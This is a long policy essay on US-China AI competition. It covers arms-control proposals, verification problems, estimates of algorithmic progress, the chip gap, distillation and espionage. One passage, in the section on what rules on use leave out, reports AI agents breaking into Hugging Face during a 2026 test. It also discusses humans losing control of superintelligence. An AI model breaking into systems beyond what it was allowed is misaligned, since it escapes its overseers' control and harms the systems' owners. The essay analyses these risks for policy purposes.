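Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes a "worsening trust deficit" between Washington and Beijing and blames much of it on the technology race. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published Dodge and Hochberg's article in July 2026. Dodge is a scholar there, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe that the American and Chinese governments want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means to get them, so they don't regard the distrust as a misunderstanding that talks could clear up.

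Skeptics of a treaty worry mainly that it would bind only one side. American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from a rule that slowed everyone else down. And a side that cheated on a ban would keep learning about the banned technology after the other side had stopped. This is a particular problem for limits on research, because research produces knowledge.

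The evidence that Beijing would cheat is indirect. Dodge and Hochberg say that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to prevent their enforcement, and they cite an account of the decline of the American telecommunications industry. They also point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets and got into roughly four. A few months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg's examples of cheating on weapons treaties are Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union and Russia, and they cite no arms control treaty that China has broken. Brands writes that China has "repeatedly cheated on other arms control commitments", but he doesn't say which.

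The trade record suggests that Beijing exploits weak enforcement, and enforcement of an AI treaty might well be weak. The espionage suggests that Beijing will use American AI against American interests, but that is different from breaking a promise to limit its own AI.

People said much the same about the Soviet Union, and American governments signed treaties with it anyway. They could do so without taking Soviet compliance on trust because, as Brands himself recounts, they used satellites to count the silos and bombers. Dodge and Hochberg answer that the Soviet record of compliance was extremely poor. They have a case, and the clearest example comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who favours AI agreements. His own paper for the collection says the Soviet Union "blatantly violated" the Biological Weapons Convention. But that convention had no inspection system, and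 laboratories are much easier to hide than missile silos. The reply to Dodge and Hochberg therefore holds only where compliance can be checked, and in this respect an AI research programme is more like a biology laboratory than a missile field. Versailles is a different sort of warning, because by Dodge and Hochberg's own account the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to act.

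### No limits on algorithms, or no agreement at all

Hidden methods and civilian uses are mainly obstacles to limiting algorithms. They don't rule out agreements to count chips, set up a hotline or keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. A case against every kind of agreement has to rest on distrust between governments or on how much they could gain by winning the race.

Dodge and Hochberg come closest to ruling out agreement altogether. They put the chance that any treaty would actually limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and they call multilateral frameworks for governing AI a diversion at best. They draw on *House of Cards*, in which the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control between real adversaries must fail for political reasons, whatever the technology. They see even the Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 as a warning, because some of the nuclear technology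 and training it spread for peaceful purposes ended up in weapons programmes.

Instead, they want the United States to go as fast as it can and to deny chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise to China and its partners. They think the West could keep its hold on these inputs for up to ten years. But to show that no treaty could be enforced, they describe how restricted Nvidia chips get past existing controls, and this also counts against a policy of denial. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They reply that governments could enforce the controls much more strictly. Denial also has the advantage of not needing China's consent. But a government that could track chips well enough to keep them out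 of China would have gone some way towards being able to count them.

Brands is almost as pessimistic. He doesn't expect an AI arms control framework "anytime soon", but allows that the two powers may someday decide that cooperation is less risky than unrestrained competition. Kania draws only the weaker conclusion that bans probably wouldn't work. She rejects the phrase "arms race" as too simple for a technology with so many uses, and proposes that militaries agree on standards for testing and on "circuit breakers" that keep people in control. As a precedent, she cites the American decision to share the design of the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

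The papers in the RAND and Perry World House collection differ more than its editors suggest when they report that the contributors "broadly agree" that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe argue this at length, and Kreps argues part of it. But Kreps also thinks that governments could monitor computing power, audit hardware and measure electricity use, and she would like AGI to arrive faster and more openly, so that states spend less time guessing about each other. Brundage thinks rules for all AI systems would be unenforceable, but that governments could agree on safety and security standards for the most advanced ones and verify compliance. Fearon says little about treaties. He sees a common American and Chinese interest in keeping AI-assisted weapons from terrorists, but expects civilian uses of AI to make cooperation on this extremely difficult. Karl Mueller,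 a RAND political scientist, recommends talks with Beijing and advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell what AGI will do, because a frightened rival might attack before AGI arrives.

Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognizable, for example by building in a cryptographic mark, running it on separate chips and networks, and requiring it to record its reasoning in a form people can follow. Auditors would check for these features, and countries outside the cartel would have to adopt them before buying advanced military systems. The cartel would not limit how good anyone's algorithms could be. Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

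The cartel couldn't easily stop a member from building an unmarked system in secret. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that it could survive such cheating only if the cheater gained no large advantage, a secret lead didn't last long, and the first state to reach AGI couldn't eliminate its rivals. If Tan is right about the prize, the cartel fails along with the treaty it was meant to replace. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt chip controls, the remedy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, because the Chinese AI company DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American controls.

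Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, accepts most of the pessimists' description but still wants a deal. He sees two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and "little sign" of an agreement. He calls for a rapid move to détente, a general easing of tension, based on AI arms control. Brands puts détente first, as one of the conditions that made Cold War agreements possible. The hotline and the partial test ban support Ferguson's order, since both came within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis and well before the détente of the 1970s, but neither limited how many weapons either side could have.

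## The case that there is no arms race and that only certain uses can be limited

Some analysts reject the premise that the great powers are racing to develop AI or soon will be, which supporters and opponents of an AI treaty mostly accept. They see AI as a general technology like electricity, and think countries are competing over it as they did over steel and chemicals. They worry that calling this competition an arms race will help to cause one. Some of them, who also study which kinds of arms control have worked, expect broad limits on AI to fail but think states might agree to rule out certain military uses.

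### What counts as an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the most exact version of the claim. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. By that definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when four conditions hold:

- Their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time.
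- The growth comes from military competition between them, rather than from causes at home.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. By this measure, a country can modernize its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race.

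Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably have comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. But he says their spending doesn't amount to an arms race, since one estimate put American military research on AI at about 0.7 percent of the defence budget in fiscal year 2020. Companies invest far more, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

This shows that military budgets did not look like an arms race in 2020. There could still be an algorithm race, because private laboratories could do most of the work while defence spending hardly changed. Scharre allows for this, writing that nations "may very well be in a technology race" to adopt AI across their economies, and he thinks a lot depends on it. Britain and Germany industrialized early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent.

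Scharre prefers to call the military competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others respond, and all of them can end up worse off even if spending doesn't surge. He worries, for example, that if one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel forced to do the same, until commanders can no longer control or stop a battle. Automated trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators responded by requiring automatic halts to trading, but no regulator has authority over rival militaries.

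He also worries that militaries will skip safety tests to field AI first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so although the case shows that haste causes accidents, it is not evidence that foreign rivalry leads militaries to rush.

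A security dilemma can be as dangerous as an arms race, but the two descriptions suggest different remedies. Rivals in an arms race can cap the weapon they are racing to build. There is no single AI weapon to cap, so Scharre recommends better testing, codes of conduct and public commitments to human control. He also advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", since other states might respond by cutting corners.

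### Many competitions

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) compares AI to the steel, chemical and electrical industries of the late nineteenth century. France, Germany, Britain, Japan, the United States and others competed in those industries, along with their companies, whereas the space race had two governments pursuing one goal. Horowitz expects AI to involve a similarly wide range of competitors if its military uses grow out of commercial products, because competitors can copy such products quickly. If the most important uses turn out to be purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, a lead could last longer and the competition would narrow to powers like the United States, China and Russia.

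He also thinks that what a military does with an invention usually matters more than who invented it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. If AI follows this pattern, a lead in algorithms matters less than people who fear an arms race think.

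Horowitz accepts that there will be races. He wrote the Foreign Policy article that predicted an AI arms race, though he expected "many AI arms races" rather than one between Washington and Beijing. He also warns that rivals will assume the worst about each other because they can't watch an AI programme grow the way they can watch a shipyard build an aircraft carrier.

His argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He set aside AGI, where he said a contest between two powers might be most pressing if the first to build it could lock in its lead, though he thought so large a lead unlikely. But people who now expect a race mostly expect it to be over AGI, so the comparison with steel and chemicals doesn't address the race they expect.

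### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, were early to warn that the language of racing could itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

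In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues don't see China talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. They doubt that even Washington has been racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened limits on advanced chip sales to China.

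They conclude that talk of a race can create one. If American leaders keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese leaders may decide that they must not lose, whatever they had planned before. American officials would then take China's acceleration as proof that they had been right.

The mechanism is plausible and is the same security dilemma that Scharre describes. But companies that profit from fear of China could still be right about China, and a government that says little in public about superintelligence could be pursuing it in secret. Both countries' spending and publications are better evidence than their leaders' statements.

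### Why some limits last and others fail

The claim that only certain uses of AI can be limited is based on history. Lamberth and Scharre argue that an arms control agreement succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible.

Whether states want a limit depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against what Lamberth and Scharre call its "horribleness". A weapon counts as horrible if it causes needless suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or threatens to destabilize a crisis or the political order. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most governments have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals because no other weapon serves the same purpose. States also hold back because they fear an enemy will retaliate in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between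 1900 and 1991, in which James Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

The feasibility of an agreement depends on four things. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do. They must be able to keep to it, even under the pressures of war. They need some way to tell whether others are keeping to it, though not necessarily formal inspections. An agreement also has a better chance if it needs fewer states. Legal status seems to matter very little, since governments have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings.

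Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and longer version of the study, tests these ideas on cases going back to antiquity, including the crossbow. Pope Urban II banned its use against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139. The crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, which is probably why the nobility hated it. Rulers wouldn't give it up for the same reason, and by the end of the twelfth century it was in widespread use.

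The restraint on bombing cities failed for a different reason. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid such bombing, and for a while they did, but a navigation error was enough to end the restraint. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held so far. Because it restricts lasers by purpose rather than power, stronger lasers don't make it obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on new weapons work better when they are based on intent, because diplomats rarely foresee the technical details. But governments gave up little of military value by agreeing to the ban, since soldiers may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. That makes it a weak precedent for limiting AI that governments think could decide a war.

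### The framework applied to AI

The table applies these tests to three possible limits. Lamberth and Scharre discuss one of them, a ban on all military AI, at length. The ratings for the other two extend their reasoning.

| Test | Ban on all military AI | Limit on training methods | Rule that humans decide on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | High | Possibly very high | Low for most states |
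| Horror or instability avoided | Depends on the use | Possibly extreme, but unproven | Extreme |
| Clear line | No | No | Mostly |
| Ability to comply | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Ability to verify | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| States needed | Many | Few now, more later | The nuclear powers |

A ban on all military AI would fail almost every test. "No AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas", because experts disagree about what counts as AI. Militaries also want AI for routine jobs that nobody considers horrible, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. A bomb guided by AI may look the same from the outside as one without it.

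A limit on training methods might prevent a greater disaster than any weapons ban, but governments would have to accept it before they had seen the disaster. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states didn't fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. The limit would have to specify technical details, which change quickly, and governments would have to enforce it on private companies. Inspections would be of limited use, because a laboratory could change its software as soon as the inspectors left. The strongest point in the limit's favor is that few states would have to agree to it, since only a few can afford to train the most advanced models. But that number will probably grow. Scharre and Lamberth report that the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

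The rule on nuclear use does well on every criterion except verification. Lamberth and Scharre say a rival probably couldn't observe how much AI a state uses in its nuclear command. A limit on training methods would be about equally hard to verify, so the verdicts on the two limits differ mainly because of how much a state could gain by cheating. A state that secretly broke a limit on training methods might gain a decisive lead, while one that handed its launch decisions to AI would not gain much over its rivals. Hidden cheating on the nuclear rule also matters less because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

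Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to a rule that humans must make launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating these decisions, and they think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. They also warn that leaders may come to rely too much on an AI's judgement. An officer who approves whatever the computer recommends would satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose, and the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi does not address this problem.

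Lamberth and Scharre suggest other narrow limits that outsiders could monitor. States worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because it was too hard to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, in an agreement modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Neither rule would require inspecting an algorithm, although a software update could quickly change a ship's behaviour.

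### What rules on use leave out

The main objection to limiting only uses is that a government could keep all of these promises and still build an AI system that nobody can control. This follows from Rendall and colleagues' argument. They fear that a race could lead to defeat by a rival or to war, but their greatest fear is that humans will lose control of superintelligence. Lamberth and Scharre's framework suits weapons, which do nothing until somebody decides to use them, but humans could lose control of an AI system during development, before any military had used it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, and no rule about weapons would have applied to them.

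Defenders of narrow limits can reply that rules on development may be unachievable, even if they are desirable. Rendall and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. They question whether anyone could verify an agreement to restrict superintelligence, and whether states would accept the monitoring it required. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They put more hope in joint research on safety. No state gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns, as the United States did with the locks on its nuclear weapons. Narrow agreements may also lead to broader ones. The 1997 ban on landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible.

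The reply makes a strong case that limiting development would be hard, but it doesn't remove the danger. Shared research helps only if someone finds a way to control superintelligence before someone else builds it, and it doesn't slow anyone down. Eleven years passed between the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and there may not be that much time with AI. Lamberth and Scharre also look beyond rules about use. They consider chips the best point of control, though they recommend that the United States and its allies restrict China's access, which is different from a limit that both sides accept. Scott Alexander still wants chip limits because better algorithms would defeat hardware controls only in the long run.

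## Are the United States and China racing on algorithms?

Companies want better algorithms whether or not they have a foreign rival, because an algorithm that halves the cost of training a model saves them money. Fast progress in algorithms therefore doesn't prove that states are racing. In a race, each side responds to the other by moving faster than commercial incentives alone would lead it to. Military budgets, which Scharre measured, would show little of this extra effort.

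### How much of AI progress comes from methods

States have little reason to race on algorithms unless better ones make a large difference, and the evidence suggests they do. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

They first needed a common scale, because tests of AI go out of date quickly. An old model scores zero on a hard new test, and a new model gets nearly everything right on an old one. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, and related capability to training compute:

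capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute when nothing else changes, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, used because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The recipe includes the training data, so the estimate counts better data as algorithmic progress.

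Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half, even if compute had stayed fixed.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Data from one Llama family imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, data from another imply twentyfold, and the full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got ninefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the reduction between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year, against about threefold in an earlier study by Ho that covered 2012 to 2023. MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing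 capability. This is the relevant measure for a country that is behind, but it is probably too high as a measure of progress in general, because a few early models, such as xAI's Grok 3, used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods and were easy to match with less.

Evidence from inside a leading company supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan says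 outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used. If so, studies that rely on outside estimates probably understate how much algorithms contributed to recent gains.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic's strongest models may be among them. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that these models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

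Some methods also work much better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. The experimenters extrapolate to about 91-fold at the scale researchers used when they introduced the transformer in 2017. The same invention would have been much less useful if nobody had bought more chips afterwards. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether gains vary with scale, so they assumed that methods help equally at every scale.

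Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this distorts companies' own measurements much. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that companies probably compare new models with recent ones, which used only somewhat less compute. In an example with invented numbers, an apparent gain of about 3.3-fold over one year falls to 2.5-fold when he holds compute constant.

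However, the dependence of algorithmic savings on scale could matter more for two countries with very different numbers of chips. If the pattern in the transformer experiments held generally, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would get slightly less than half the saving from the same discovery.

### Trading methods for chips

Suppose that one side has only a tenth as much compute as the other. If methods improve sixfold a year, its methods have to be *t* years ahead to make up the difference, where

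6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

That is a lead of about 15 months. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and for a 25-fold shortage of computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

| Yearly saving from better methods | Lead that offsets a tenfold shortage | Lead that offsets a 25-fold shortage |
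|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 35 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 22 months |
| 9-fold | 13 months | 18 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 14 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 9 months |

Faster progress makes a lead in methods more valuable. By these figures, a country short of chips could in principle catch up through better methods. But 15 months is a very long lead in this field. Ho and colleagues found that the ten strongest models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

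A state short of chips would also struggle to build up such a lead, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so that a slowdown in compute slows the methods too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes the dependence explicit:

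software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same number of researchers and a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would progress at about 35 percent of its rival's pace. To keep up, it would need more than six times as much research labour. AI systems could supply some of that labour, but they also need chips. The exponents are only one guess at how labour and compute combine, but whatever their exact values, the side with fewer chips will tend to fall behind in methods too if it relies only on its own discoveries.

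### How a lead in methods leaks away

A rival doesn't have to rely on its own discoveries, however. The 15-month calculation assumes that the leader can keep its methods secret, and the rival could get them in several ways.

The simplest way to learn a rival's algorithms is to read about them. DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained its R1 model, and Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, so knowledge flows from China to the United States as well. American companies have become more guarded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

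Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that the Chinese government has used both rewards and coercion to bring AI researchers to China, and that American policies helped by driving foreign talent away (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). An experienced engineer can be more useful than a stolen document. Lohn draws a comparison with the most advanced chipmaking machines, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. He worries that companies are now writing down more of this kind of experience so that their AI systems can use it, which makes it easier to steal.

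A rival can also copy a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, a developer sends huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers create fraudulent accounts to do this, and that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of it. Some of Anthropic's code, which leaked in March 2026, included a routine for feeding bad data to anyone who tried to copy its product.

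The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes further and treats distillation as the main reason Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind since early 2025. In its account, the lag is the time between copying an American model and releasing a Chinese one. The steady lag is some evidence of copying, but not strong evidence, because leading American companies are also only a few months apart and published research would keep the followers close even if nobody copied. Distillation helps a follower catch up but does little to put it ahead, which limits its value in a race.

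China could obtain American companies' methods through espionage. Lohn describes the American AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience defending against foreign intelligence services, and their business depends on giving large numbers of people access to their models. The incentive to steal has grown as companies hold back their strongest systems. When Anthropic's Mythos was unavailable to the public, China couldn't test it and, in Lohn's view, would have had to steal the model to find out what it could do.

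These leaks greatly reduce the value of a lead. If a leader's methods improve sixfold a year but a rival gets each new one after six months, the lead can make up for only about a 2.4-fold shortage of compute, not a tenfold one.

### The gap in chips and in finished models

China is far behind in chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest data centres in China. Epoch AI bought satellite photographs and used the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could take. It then used Huawei's chip sales to work out what chips were probably inside. The result was the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's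 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power.

The gap in production may be even wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Spending is lopsided too. Kyle Chan of Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in a single year.

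Chinese companies use chips inside China and also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, made before Washington acted against such rentals in November.

Kaplan's disclosure implies that a Chinese laboratory that knew Anthropic's methods could probably train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models on hardware that China already has. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. If the chips at Horinger ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Huawei's software might slow the run, but even at half that efficiency it would take about ten weeks.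 The shortage of chips instead limits how many experiments a laboratory can run before training and how many customers it can serve afterwards.

China lags the United States much less in finished models than in chips. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind, and Chan says several months or more. On Ho and colleagues' scale, half a year of progress at the frontier equals about a fivefold increase in compute, while the gap in chip production is 25-fold or more. Rented and smuggled chips probably explain part of the difference, and efficient methods and distillation the rest, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much each contributes.

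China's lag may be growing. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that in November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That would suggest that China depended heavily on these sources, but if the lag stays at six months, Chinese methods are better than the American accusations imply.

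### What chip controls have done to Chinese research

American controls on chip exports are the clearest case of one government's policy affecting the other country's algorithms. People often argue that the shortage forced Chinese laboratories to get more out of the chips they had. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) makes this argument, citing DeepSeek's R1, which competed with leading American models in January 2025 but cost a fraction as much to train.

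On a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan said that the controls have worked in the near term because they limit Chinese laboratories' compute, slow them down and make it harder to train very large models. But he thinks that in the longer term they give Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry and find cheaper ways of computing. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with him, also said that chip restrictions had forced Chinese developers to become more efficient.

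It is hard to tell how much of this efficiency the controls caused. American companies have also been improving their methods very quickly, despite having far more chips, so a shortage is clearly not the only reason researchers economize. Any company that pays for computing wants to use less of it. Distillation may also have made some Chinese models look cheaper to develop than they were, since their training cost leaves out what it cost to develop the model they copied.

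Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Tadepalli's formula would predict this. The export controls have probably slowed Chinese research overall while pushing it towards methods that save compute.

### Who is racing whom

American officials talk as though the two countries are racing. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Edelman thinks this language mostly justifies policies that officials already wanted. He thinks American politicians find it easier to build support for a policy when they can point to a competitor, as they did with the Soviet Union.

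Even a pretext can have effects. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win. If fear of China leads Washington to drop rules that would have slowed the labs, then rivalry between the two countries is speeding up American AI, even if the companies are thinking only about each other.

Spending figures suggest that the United States and China are mostly racing on algorithms. Al Majalla puts private investment in American AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025 and direct federal contracts at just over $7 billion in 2026, a ratio of about 40 to 1. Scharre said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He calls the military rivalry an "adoption competition" and expects the outcome to depend more on how armed forces are organized than on who has the best technology.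 Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, but this too is mainly about using it.

Secrecy isn't clear evidence of a race between states either. Anthropic's worry about "other AI developers" would apply as much to OpenAI as to DeepSeek. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures in November 2026, he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage. Pachocki published the figures to help the laboratories agree on limits, and Kaplan soon published Anthropic's in return. Companies with the same government can exchange such figures more easily than rivals in Washington and Beijing can.

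Governments have also started to restrict foreigners' access to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and a month later Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' use of some of China's. These moves are better evidence of a contest between states than speeches are. But like the chip controls, they are meant to hold the other side back, and they don't show that either government is putting more effort into finding better algorithms itself.

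American companies have called for such measures too. In May 2026, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten chip controls and disrupt Chinese distillation so that democracies could secure their lead. These measures would also leave Anthropic with weaker competitors.

China's behaviour is the strongest evidence that the two states aren't racing to build the most powerful AI first. Chan describes Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They think AI is transformative and want it in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, but AGI isn't their overriding goal. Lohn says that China is running "a different AI race", in which its companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. Late in 2025 Washington loosened its controls on some advanced chips. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought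 any of them, apparently because Beijing preferred to support its own manufacturers even if that meant shortages. If Beijing expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world, it would probably have bought the chips. As Rendall and colleagues argue, Washington's willingness to let China buy them is also evidence that the United States isn't racing.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing. Beijing may have refused American chips because it feared that Washington would cut off the supply in a crisis, as a government preparing for a long race might. In 2026 it was reportedly preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Edelman, who doubts that a race drives most American policy, thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into politics and economics in China than in the United States.

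On balance, the evidence supports two kinds of competition. Companies, most of them American, are racing each other to find better algorithms, and would be even if China had no AI industry. The two governments are competing over chips, markets and the use of AI, and each is trying to keep its best technology from the other. So far, the governments are only partly in a race over algorithms. American chip controls have given Chinese laboratories an extra reason to work on efficiency, but China's effect on American research is harder to find outside speeches and arguments for lighter regulation.

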